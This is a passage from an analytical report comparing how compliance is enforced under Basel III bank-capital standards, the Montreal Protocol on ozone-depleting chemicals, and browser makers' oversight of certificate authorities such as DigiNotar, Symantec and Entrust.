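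The EU received the worst grade for exempting some derivatives from the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. Under this charge, part of the Basel III standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, banks must hold capital in case a derivative loses value because the other party becomes less creditworthy. The EU exempted trades with many customers, including pension funds and ordinary companies that use derivatives to hedge. The report also criticised EU credit rules for their discount for small firms and for permanently allowing banks to leave some loans out of their internal models.

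The Committee published a preliminary assessment of the EU's draft rules in October 2012, eight months before the EU adopted the final version, so the EU still had time to change them. GlobalCapital's *Europe’s bank capital definitions, risk-weight cherry-picking come under fire from Basel* reported that the draft was materially non-compliant on internal models and on the definition of capital. By 2014 the grade for the definition of capital had risen to largely compliant, but the grade for internal models had not improved.

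In its published reply, the EU argued that it made little sense to change the law when the Committee was about to rewrite the CVA charge. It also pointed out that every bank in the sample was well capitalised even after correction for the deviations. The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) added that the EU applied standards designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. European rules therefore cover more banks than Basel requires, but that does not explain why the largest banks needed the exemptions too.

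The EU corrected several smaller problems during the assessment. These were partly matters for the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed technical standards. The major deviations were in a law passed by the European Parliament and national governments. Fitch, a credit rating agency, thought that fixing all of them would require changing that law, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). So the EU fixed the easier problems and left the ones that determined its grade. Downs would predict this from a system with no penalty, but it also fits the simpler explanation that technical standards are quicker to change than laws.

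The Committee graded the United States on the same day. Seven of 13 components were compliant, four were largely compliant and two were materially non-compliant, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation*. The two weak components were securitisation (bundling loans into securities) and market risk. Reuters (2014) reported that the overall grade was largely compliant because the deviations had a limited effect on stability and did not give American banks a big competitive advantage. Both overall grades were one notch above the worst component's grade, the most the current guide would normally allow.

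### What happened to the deviations

The EU made its discount for small firms more generous in 2019. The discount had covered only borrowers who owed a bank up to €1.5 million. It now applies in full to the first €2.5 million a firm owes, and the rest gets a 15 percent discount. The law that introduced the final Basel III standards from January 2025 kept both the discount and the CVA exemptions, but banks must now tell supervisors what the charge on exempt trades would have been.

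Meanwhile the Basel standards moved closer to European practice. In 2014 the assessors had objected to EU rules that split a mortgage into a safer and a riskier part with different risk weights. The Committee's revisions of December 2017 allow this split. They also cut the standard weight for a loan to a small firm with no credit rating from 100 to 85 percent. The EU applies about 76 percent to the first €2.5 million of such a loan, so the gap has shrunk from 24 percentage points to nine without the EU raising its weight.

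The EU may not have caused these changes, since other members also wanted standards that matched risks more closely. But a large member can both ignore a grade and influence the standard, while a small country on FATF's grey list can do neither.

Britain inherited the small-firm discount from the EU. Its Prudential Regulation Authority decided to remove the discount from the general rules and lower each bank's individual capital requirement to offset the resulting increase. This brings the general rules closer to the Basel text while keeping the total capital required for these loans about the same.

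In the deterrence inequality, the programme has a high q, because a deviation that survives until the cut-off date almost always appears in a published report. L is very small for a member like the EU. No foreign regulator shut out European banks because of the grade, and investors had little reason to worry about banks that held much more capital than the minimum. G was also real, since the discount pleased small businesses and the banks that lend to them. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest, but legislators were hard to persuade when non-compliance had no visible consequences.

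Defenders of the programme can reply that most of its effect comes before the grade is published, so the grade is the wrong thing to judge. The 1,200 deviations support this reply for ordinary repairs, but it is weaker for deviations that a government has chosen deliberately and that matter most to its banks. The EU saw the criticism in draft and then in public, and more than ten years later it still has both of the main exceptions.

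### Late rules in the United States, the EU and Britain

The final parts of Basel III were due to take effect in January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of Covid-19. They include an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirements by using its own risk models. Risk-weighted assets calculated with those models must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give.

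The United States has been the main obstacle. Its regulators proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. After heavy lobbying by the banks, a senior Federal Reserve official outlined a milder version in 2024, and in 2025 new officials began work on another proposal. The country still had no final rules at the end of September 2025.

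Other members did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on market risk twice, to January 2027. It also lets banks use lower weights for some mortgages and company loans when they calculate the output floor, in some cases until the end of 2032. Britain postponed its rules by a year, also to January 2027, citing uncertainty in the United States. The Committee had warned the G20 in 2020 that delay by some members puts pressure on those that keep to the timetable.

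Even so, most members have adopted the standards. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2025, the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions, and the market risk rules in nearly 40 percent. The United States counts as only one of the 27 jurisdictions in these percentages, so they understate how much of the world's banking is still outside the rules.

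The Committee responded to the delays mainly by repeating that members should implement the standards in full and as soon as possible. In October 2025 it also renamed the third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) said this would make the order of the grades clearer, but the new name also makes a significant failure sound milder.

The new handbook contains one tougher measure. The Committee will automatically list a member as non-compliant on its website if the member has not published final rules for all applicable parts of the revised capital standards by 1 January 2028. Until now a member could avoid a bad grade on a new standard for years by not adopting it, because the assessors had no final rules to examine.

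However, a member can easily remove the automatic grade by publishing final rules, even weak ones. Its entry then changes to "to be determined" until the assessment is complete. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) puts Britain's report on the new capital rules in late 2028 and the American and EU reports in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the standards were due to take effect.

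## Ozone protection: assistance first and caution second

The Montreal Protocol commits its members, called parties, to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every UN member state now belongs. When a government misses a target, the other parties usually start by offering it money and technical help. They can also suspend some of its rights, but have hardly ever come close to doing so.

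### Who can start a case, and who decides

The parties adopted their non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it six years later. Under the revised text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin in three ways:

- Another party complains in writing to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, and supplies evidence. The accused party normally has three months to reply.
- The Secretariat notices a possible breach and asks the party to explain. If the party does not answer within three months, or talks fail to settle the matter, the Secretariat passes it on.
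- The party itself reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

All three routes lead to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected for two years from different regions. It meets twice a year and looks for an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if the government invites it. A party can discuss its own case with the Committee but cannot help write or adopt the recommendation.

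The recommendation goes to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which includes all members. The Meeting can choose from three classes of response, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. Class A is assistance, such as training, equipment, money or help with collecting data. Class B is a caution. Class C is suspension of treaty rights, including the rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to receive funding.

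Developing countries also get help before they breach the treaty. They have later deadlines, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid their extra compliance costs. By the end of 1995 it had spent more than $450 million on over 1,100 projects to eliminate more than 60,000 tonnes of chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). That is roughly $7,500 a tonne. The same meeting confirmed that developing countries' ability to meet their targets would depend on this funding, so donors have a reason to pay on time. The Implementation Committee exchanges information with the Fund, which helps the committee find out whether a country missed a target because a project was late.

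### Most breaches are a matter of arithmetic

Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. Its consumption is:

**Consumption = production + imports − exports**

The parties measure most of these chemicals in ODP tonnes, or weight multiplied by ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 has a potential of 1. HCFC-22, a refrigerant from a group of chemicals that partly replaced CFCs, has a potential of 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it equal one ODP tonne.

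A developing country's HCFC limit is a percentage of its baseline, which is its average consumption in 2009 and 2010. In 2025 the limit fell to 32.5 percent. That year the Committee backed Guinea's request to correct its consumption to 1.03 ODP tonnes for 2009 and 0.75 for 2010. Those figures give a baseline of 0.89 and a limit of about 0.29 ODP tonnes, or 5.3 tonnes of HCFC-22. If Guinea produces and exports none and its customs office records imports of six tonnes, it is in breach.

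Unlike the Basel assessors, the Committee does not have to decide whether a breach is "significant", so it can pursue tiny ones. North Korea had promised to produce no more than 24.80 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2021 but reported 24.81. Four years later the Committee was still demanding an explanation, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. In 2025 Israel reported itself for a proportionally much larger breach, having consumed 4.33 ODP tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 1.6.

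Governments can sometimes change their baselines, and a higher baseline means a higher limit. Eight of the Committee's 17 recommendations in November 2025 dealt with requests for baseline changes. The Committee told Armenia and Somalia that their evidence was insufficient.

The arithmetic also depends on governments sending in their figures. Only 82 of the 126 parties that owed data for 1993 had reported by December 1995. In November 2025, the Committee's recommendation on reporting named only four countries. This is a big improvement, but data submitted on time can still be inaccurate.

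### Russia announces that it will miss the deadline

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and supplied much of the region. It had to stop making and using CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996. In May 1995, in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, it warned the other parties that it might miss this deadline.

Russia really was unable to comply. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, explains that it had met its earlier targets because its economy had collapsed, not because its factories had switched to other chemicals. Imported substitutes were expensive. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet collapse was a case of force majeure (an event that makes keeping a promise impossible), and that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol.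 The second argument was weak, because Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendment that required the phase-out.

Russia had not formally asked the Implementation Committee to open a case, but the Committee treated the statement as a self-report. Russia went along with this and sent representatives.

In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties refused to extend the deadline, although it effectively accepted that Russia would miss it. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, the parties recommended international aid, but Russia had to report its progress every year, and donors were to hold back money if the Committee had unresolved questions. The decision also allowed Russia to keep exporting to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, as long as it prevented them from reselling the chemicals. This implied that Russia could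 not export to other industrialised countries.

Russia objected that the Committee had gone straight to class C by recommending trade limits. It read the three classes of response as a sequence, with assistance first and a caution second. The text calls the list "indicative" and does not require any order. But most people would expect an enforcement ladder to work the way Russia described, and the parties had not yet formally found Russia in breach.

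The Russian delegate demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the dissent. Werksman thought this "consensus minus one" rule might matter more in future than the decision itself, because it stops a party from vetoing action against itself. But a party might still block a decision if one other party also objected. Werksman also noted that some of the developing countries that pressed for tighter export limits competed with Russia for the remaining legal market.

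### Paying the factories to close

Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF paid in instalments, the first of which was $8.6 million. Before the second, the GEF's governing council asked the Implementation Committee for its opinion, and then required confirmation that Russia had answered the Committee's questions. The Committee could therefore help to withhold the remaining aid.

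The formal caution came in 1998. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, Russia had consumed 13,955 ODP tonnes of the banned chemicals in 1996, none of it under an exemption, but had also cut its CFC consumption by about 41 percent in a year. The parties agreed to treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it met a list of dated targets. If it failed, they would consider class C measures, which might include cutting off its supplies of CFCs. This combination of a corrective action plan and a threat came three years after the trade limits to which Russia had objected.

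Aid for refrigerator and spray-can manufacturers did not solve the problem while cheap Russian CFCs remained available. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories* reported that in October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to compensate Russian CFC producers for closing, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility.

Production then doubled, from 14,196 ODP tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The producers may have been building up stocks to sell after they closed, or meeting demand. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia also missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. The parties did not carry out their threat. Russia stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000. The seven producers received their money after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank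 committed to monitoring the plants for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

The closures cost about $26 million. The World Bank calculated that this was 90 cents per kilogram of annual production and believed no similar international project had been more cost-effective. But it used production in 2000, the final year, when output was inflated. Using 1998 production, the cost is about $1.85 per kilogram, which is still very little for permanently closing one of the world's largest CFC industries.

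Production ended nearly five years after the deadline. An expert advising the Committee in 1995 had expected a delay of up to four years if Russia received no aid. The longer delay does not prove that the aid was useless, since the aid arrived slowly and his estimate could have been too optimistic. Without help, some Russian manufacturers would have gone bankrupt and stopped using CFCs. The advisory panel had acknowledged that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out for this reason, but eliminate thousands of jobs.

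The closure of the producers is the strongest evidence that the money had an effect. They were making more CFCs than they had in years and could probably have continued. The case is weaker evidence that a caution works, because Russia missed its targets after receiving one and the parties imposed no further penalty.

### How often the parties go further

The Committee's recommendations had reached number 1,083 on the Secretariat's list by November 2025. One case can produce recommendations for years, and many entries concern baselines, licences or late data. Only six of the 17 recommendations that month dealt with parties that had exceeded their limits or broken an agreed plan. The list therefore cannot be used to count breaches or calculate a simple success rate.

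Most parties that exceed their limits eventually return to compliance, though it can take a long time. The Committee congratulated Libya on doing so in 2025, ten years after the Meeting of the Parties approved its corrective action plan. The parties often take no further action on small breaches. When Russia reported that it had exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to a country outside the relevant amendments, the parties decided that its new controls were enough, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*.

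Since 1998 the parties have given dozens of countries a caution much like Russia's, with the same warning about class C. None of these cautions has led to a formal suspension of rights. The parties came closest to a suspension in 1995, when they limited Russian exports. Werksman argues that class C was the only possible legal basis for those limits, but the decision did not mention class C and was so vague that it was debatable whether it banned anything.

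North Korea is testing this restraint. After a tiny excess in 2021, it exceeded its HCFC limits in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Committee warned that it would recommend that the parties consider trade measures unless North Korea explained itself and submitted a new plan by 15 September. The Meeting of the Parties adopted another decision on North Korea that November.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

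All the cases described so far began with a government's own figures. The most serious known breach since 2010, when developing countries were due to stop making CFCs, did not appear in any government's report.

Scientists measure CFCs in the air at stations around the world. Because they know how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, they can estimate how much is still being released. Old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, so some emissions are expected, but these should gradually fall. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or 25 percent. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the rise, and the pattern of pollution suggested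 new production in eastern Asia.

Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the source. The group reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) uses measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 readings jumped when the wind came from a polluted area, and the researchers used weather models to trace where the air had come from. They estimated that eastern China's emissions rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because large areas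 of the world have no suitable station nearby.

China's reports under the treaty had shown no such production. The government may well have believed them, because illegal workshops do not report to a ministry. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC producers, but paying registered factories to close does not prevent people from setting up illegal production elsewhere.

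The treaty bodies never made a formal finding against China. In 2018 and 2019 the Meeting of the Parties asked its scientific and technical panels to investigate, called on governments to share information, and began looking for weaknesses in monitoring. China inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders, but the quantities its inspectors reported finding were far too small to explain the emissions.

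Emissions then fell quickly. Later studies put the global total for 2019 at about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average, and found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure led to the Chinese enforcement that punished the companies and stopped most of the production. Exposure worked without a finding, caution or referral from the treaty bodies, probably because the producers were also breaking Chinese law, so the government had much less reason to protect them than the EU had to protect its discount for small firms.

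Annual reports make p, the chance of detection in the deterrence inequality, high for breaches that a government knows about and is willing to report. They do little to detect secret production. Air measurements can detect it wherever it happens, but scientists took about five years to publish the evidence on CFC-11, and the measurements could identify a region but not a company.

The parties now have a similar problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22. Reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but measured emissions did not. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites recent studies suggesting that eastern and northern China may account for 20 to 50 percent of the gap. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2026), in November 2025 the parties issued an invitation to countries with HCFC-22 plants. They also adopted a decision that month on expanding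 regional air monitoring.

### Does help work better than punishment?

People who favour the managerial school often cite the Montreal Protocol. Its parties have phased out almost all CFCs with plenty of aid and almost no formal penalties. The protocol required countries to eliminate whole classes of useful chemicals, so its record seems to contradict the enforcement school's claim that demanding agreements need severe punishments.

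Countries with affordable substitutes may have needed little help or pressure. Substitutes soon became cheap for many uses, and large chemical companies had new products to sell, so G, the gain from a breach, was small. The two hardest cases fit this explanation, since substitutes were expensive for Russia in 1995 and Chinese foam makers could save money by using CFC-11.

Critics also point out that few other treaties offer so much money. This limits how widely the lesson applies, but it does not show that aid was ineffective. The Russian closures cost donors relatively little because a few factories produced all the CFCs. It would be much harder to buy compliance from thousands of small companies, or from companies that expected to earn billions by breaking the rules.

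The most serious objection is that trade limits backed up the aid. Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. If Russia had left, it would have risked losing legal export markets in developing countries and the goodwill of the governments it was asking for money. A country that left the Montreal Protocol could also find it hard to buy refrigerants, whereas North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty without losing much that it valued. By keeping countries in the treaty, the trade limits gave the milder steps time to work.

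The record supports the claim that conditional aid can work on a government that admits its problem and would lose something by leaving. This claim is narrower than the managerial one, and the record does not show that aid works better than punishment. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar countries that received only aid with others that faced only penalties, but the parties have never run a penalties-only system.

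## Website certificates: a standards forum whose rules browsers enforce

In the five systems described so far, an international body judges governments. Website certificates have a comparable system for companies. The organisation that writes the rules cannot put a company out of business for failing to meet them, but the makers of web browsers can.

A website certificate is a digital file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, such as a bank's, rather than an impostor's. It links the site's address to a cryptographic key that the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Before signing a certificate, an authority should check that the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking the applicant to post a secret code there.

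Each browser has a list of trusted authorities and accepts a signature from any of them for almost any site. A careless authority can therefore endanger even sites that buy their certificates from a more careful one. Someone who gets a false certificate for a bank and can divert its customers' traffic can read their passwords without the browser showing a warning.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

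The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, writes the Baseline Requirements. These cover how authorities check applicants, what a certificate must contain and how quickly an authority must revoke (cancel) a faulty one. The Forum has no legal status and, according to its *Bylaws*, "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others".

A new rule needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and half plus one of those cast by software makers. If 24 authorities and four browser makers vote, it needs 16 authorities and three browser makers, so two browser makers can block it.

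Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (the organisation behind Firefox) each decide which authorities to trust. They require authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements and pass regular audits, and they can add their own rules. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about 13 months. Apple then announced that its browser would reject certificates with longer lifetimes from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla did the same.

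Losing a browser's trust is a third-party consequence for the Forum's purposes, but a sanction under the browser maker's own programme. This sanction is much more severe than any the IAEA or ICAO can impose, because few sites will buy a certificate that makes Chrome show visitors a warning page.

### From a public log to removal

Detection relies on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that record new certificates and that nobody can secretly edit. A log returns a signed timestamp for each entry, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these timestamps. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never ordered, and researchers can scan them for errors. The logs cannot show whether the authority did its checks properly before signing.

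An authority that learns of a breach must report it on Mozilla's public bug tracker. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines*, which the browser makers share, describe what the report should contain. Since March 2025 the authority has had 72 hours to publish a first notice and 14 days to publish a full report on the causes and planned repairs, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Incident Response Done Right*. In January 2026 CFCA, a Chinese authority, missed the 14-day deadline by two weeks and had to open another case about the delay.

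Browser staff, competitors and members of the public then question the authority on the tracker. The authority lists its repairs as a corrective action plan, and CCADB revised the guidelines partly to track such promises. Meanwhile, the authority must revoke the faulty certificates within 24 hours for the most serious errors and five days for others. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* requires an authority that expects to miss the deadline to explain how revoking on time would seriously harm third parties such as public services.

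If the answers don't satisfy a browser maker, it can announce a date after which it will reject the authority's new certificates. The most severe step is to reject the old ones too. Browser makers don't have to take these steps in order, and, unlike at ICAO, no timetable escalates a case automatically. Whether a case moves forward depends on people reading the reports. Mozilla (2025) listed faster responses to new cases, and more "digging, scrutiny, and follow-up questions", among the improvements it still had to make.

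### DigiNotar: removal within days

In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* reports that some were in the names of the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. Somebody used one for google.com to intercept connections to Google, mostly from Iran.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) called complete removal a last resort. DigiNotar had discovered and revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many others existed. CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), an American government alert, recorded that Microsoft, Google and Apple also issued updates to protect their users.

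The Dutch government depended on DigiNotar for its online services. At the government's request, Mozilla initially continued to accept a separate group of government certificates, but it rejected those too after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurances. A Dutch minister said he had persuaded Microsoft to delay its update to limit the damage to automated systems, according to *Dutch govt and diginotar refuse to revoke compromised CA certs via OCSP*, a bug report by the Firefox user ebosman. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

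A gradual phase-out would have made little sense here, because attackers were already using the false certificates and every extra week would have exposed more people.

### Symantec: three years from discovery to removal

Symantec was one of the largest authorities in 2015, when a certificate for google.com that Google had never ordered appeared in the public logs. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome had started requiring logging that January, but only for "extended validation" (EV) certificates, for which the authority also checks the customer's legal identity.

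Symantec said its staff had created the certificate as a test, and admitted to 23 such certificates. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) wrote that he and his Google colleagues then found several more with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered.

Google responded with the equivalent of a corrective action plan. It asked Symantec for the cause of each failure, a dated list of repairs and an outside security audit. It also required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Symantec dismissed three employees over the test certificates.

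In January 2017 an independent researcher found more wrongly issued certificates. Most of the new problems came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four outside partners that could issue certificates under Symantec's name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public case file, explains that CrossCert employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's system and that Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied on audits to supervise its partners but had not noticed that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. Another partner's audit described badly trained staff and an insecure network. Symantec made that partner carry out a 90-day repair plan but did not check the certificates the partner had already issued.

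Google and Mozilla gave very different counts of bad certificates. Mozilla's file lists 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. In March 2017 Google said that the 127 first reported had grown to at least 30,000, and a press report quoted by Boing Boing (2017) repeated the larger figure. That figure is close to the total number of active certificates from the four partners, which add up to 31,489 in a Symantec filing. Many of these were probably fine, but the records were too poor for anyone to be sure.

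Google proposed at the same time to stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates in stages. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that Symantec called this irresponsible. Google had rejected immediate removal because Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 percent of the certificate checks Firefox performed. Removing them all at once would have caused error messages across the web and taught people to ignore them. One developer suggested warnings that grew stronger with each release. Google's engineers had considered that, but visitors would have kept sending private data over the suspect connection while the warning was displayed.

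After months of public argument, the two sides reached a simpler timetable, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out:

| Date | What changed in Chrome |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Symantec's new certificates had to come from systems run by DigiCert, another authority |
| April 2018 | Certificates from before 1 June 2016 stopped working |
| October 2018 | All other certificates from Symantec's old systems stopped working, with a few exceptions |

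Symantec had been logging all its certificates since June 2016, so outsiders could check the newer ones. The 2015 logging requirement had not fixed the company's problems, but it let Google give owners of the newer certificates an extra six months. Owners of the oldest certificates still had more than eight months to replace them.

Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake of roughly 30 percent in DigiCert. The sale was a much milder outcome than bankruptcy, and it may have made Symantec more willing to cooperate.

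The browser makers also missed some warnings. Symantec's auditors had reported two years in a row that some customers that could issue certificates themselves lacked proper audits. Mozilla acknowledges that it made no comment when it learned of this.

### Entrust: removed for broken promises

Entrust lost the browsers' trust in 2024, although nobody had shown that its errors let anyone impersonate a site. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) dates the company's persistent technical problems back to 2020. In one early case, Entrust issued 395 certificates that gave "NA" as the customer's state or province, then missed the deadline for revoking them (Mozilla, *CA/Entrust Issues*). Entrust promised Mozilla that it would report future incidents within one business day and tell customers promptly when it had to revoke their certificates.

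In March 2024 Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team alerted Entrust to a fault in its EV certificates. About 26,700 of them lacked a link to a policy document. Entrust should have revoked these within five days, as its employee Paul van Brouwershaven acknowledged in *Entrust*, one of the company's incident reports. It missed the deadline and, according to Mozilla, deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates for a time.

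The investigation also found that another 1,963 EV certificates lacked a required identifier. A further 6,008 certificates contradicted Entrust's own policy document because of a misplaced sentence. Entrust decided not to revoke these and reported the problem late.

In May, Mozilla compiled a public list of the incidents and asked Entrust for a formal response. Mozilla considered the original errors fairly minor, but thought Entrust's handling of them had made things much worse. Entrust's first response was badly received, and participants on Mozilla's mailing list also criticised the report Entrust published in June.

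Google announced its decision on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and "unmet improvement commitments" in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November. Apple and Mozilla set their cut-offs at 15 and 30 November, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. All three used the timestamp from the public logs, so Entrust could not avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates.

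Existing certificates worked until they expired, up to 398 days after issue. A site owner who renewed on the last permitted day therefore had until December 2025 to find another supplier. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could also set their own computers to keep trusting them. These terms protected customers much better than the Symantec phase-out had, but Google could be patient because Entrust's old certificates were not dangerous.

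Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) said the errors came from misreading the rules and stressed that the errors were not about security. In *Restoring Trust*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), promised that the company would work its way back onto Chrome's list. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

An authority that will not revoke certificates on time after a harmless mistake may not do so after a dangerous one. That is the argument for removing Entrust, although removal seems a harsh penalty for missing links. Entrust had also promised to improve, so Google was punishing a failed corrective action plan more than the errors that led to it.

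### Later removals and the overall record

Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome rejects certificates they issued after 31 July that year. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reports that Google again cited a pattern of concerning behaviour and that older certificates kept working.

These cases cannot show whether the threat of removal improves authorities that stay on the lists. Deepak Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, came closer to an answer by running automated checks on certificates that browsers trusted. The error rate had fallen sharply since 2012, to 0.02 percent of certificates issued in 2017, mostly because a few very large authorities made hardly any mistakes. Many small ones still made them regularly. Among large authorities, frequent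 errors were correlated with action by browser makers. But automation also reduces mistakes, so the threat of removal may not explain the decline. The checks could also find only errors visible in the certificate itself, so they would have missed most of what went wrong at CrossCert.

### Why browser makers can enforce these rules

The deterrence inequality explains much of this system's strength. Public logs raise p, the chance that a violation is detected. L is large because an authority that loses a major browser's trust loses almost all of its certificate business. G, the gain from breaking the rules, is usually small by comparison. Entrust, for example, mainly spared its customers the trouble of replacing certificates at short notice.

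The browser makers can also impose this loss with fairly little disruption to everyone else. Many certificate authorities sell nearly identical products, so a site can switch supplier, whereas passengers can't easily replace Thailand's aviation regulator. Only a handful of companies need to act. Access to advanced chips or computing power is the most obvious comparable point of control over AI developers.

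Even these few companies prefer to act together. If only one browser rejects a certificate, visitors tend to blame the browser. During the Symantec case, Gerv (2017) wrote for Mozilla that choosing an earlier date than Google's would mean "leading on compatibility risk", and that Mozilla would accept Google's date by default. Chrome has far more users than Firefox, so Google has the most influence over when an authority loses its customers.

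When one browser maker acts against a certificate authority, public evidence helps the others follow. Anyone could read the Symantec file, including the company's replies. Mozilla withdrew three of its accusations when the evidence did not support them. The file also helps outsiders notice if a browser maker treats a similar case differently.

### Objections to the browsers' power

Google competes with some of the companies it judges. It opened its own certificate authority in January 2017, the month the second Symantec investigation began. The Symantec timetable exempted authorities that Symantec's customers ran independently, and by that April Google and Apple were the only such customers left. There was a technical reason to exempt them, since neither had relied on Symantec's staff to check applicants. But a court would normally expect a judge with this kind of conflict of interest to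 step aside.

Mozilla, which has no certificate authority of its own to promote, reached the same conclusion as Google about both Symantec and Entrust. This is the best evidence that the decisions were not simply commercial. In Symantec's case the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mozilla was reluctant to depart from Google's timetable.

An authority that disagrees with a browser's decision has no independent body to appeal to. It can argue on the mailing lists, apply again later or go to court. Under Chrome's policy, Google judges whether an authority's value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it, which gives Google a lot of discretion. An EU law adopted in 2024 limits this discretion slightly by requiring browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that EU governments supervise. Browser makers can still take precautions after a security breach.

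The penalty also harms site owners who have done nothing wrong. One told Google in 2017 that he had lost his certificates when browsers stopped trusting StartCom, a cheap supplier, and that no other authority offered the same product. Withdrawing trust gradually reduces the disruption, but someone still has to replace the certificates.

Larger authorities also get more time. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec kept part of its business running for three years after the first discovery, although the danger from DigiNotar was much more immediate. DigiCert, by then one of the largest authorities, was late in revoking 83,267 certificates in the summer of 2024. The delay involved a legal dispute, according to DigiCert (2024), and one reviewer on the tracker accepted that revoking them faster would have had major implications for critical infrastructure. DigiCert finished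 within days and remained trusted. A better response may explain the difference from Entrust as much as greater size does.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, now serves more websites than any other authority. No browser maker has had to remove an authority that large, and smaller authorities might struggle to replace so many certificates quickly.

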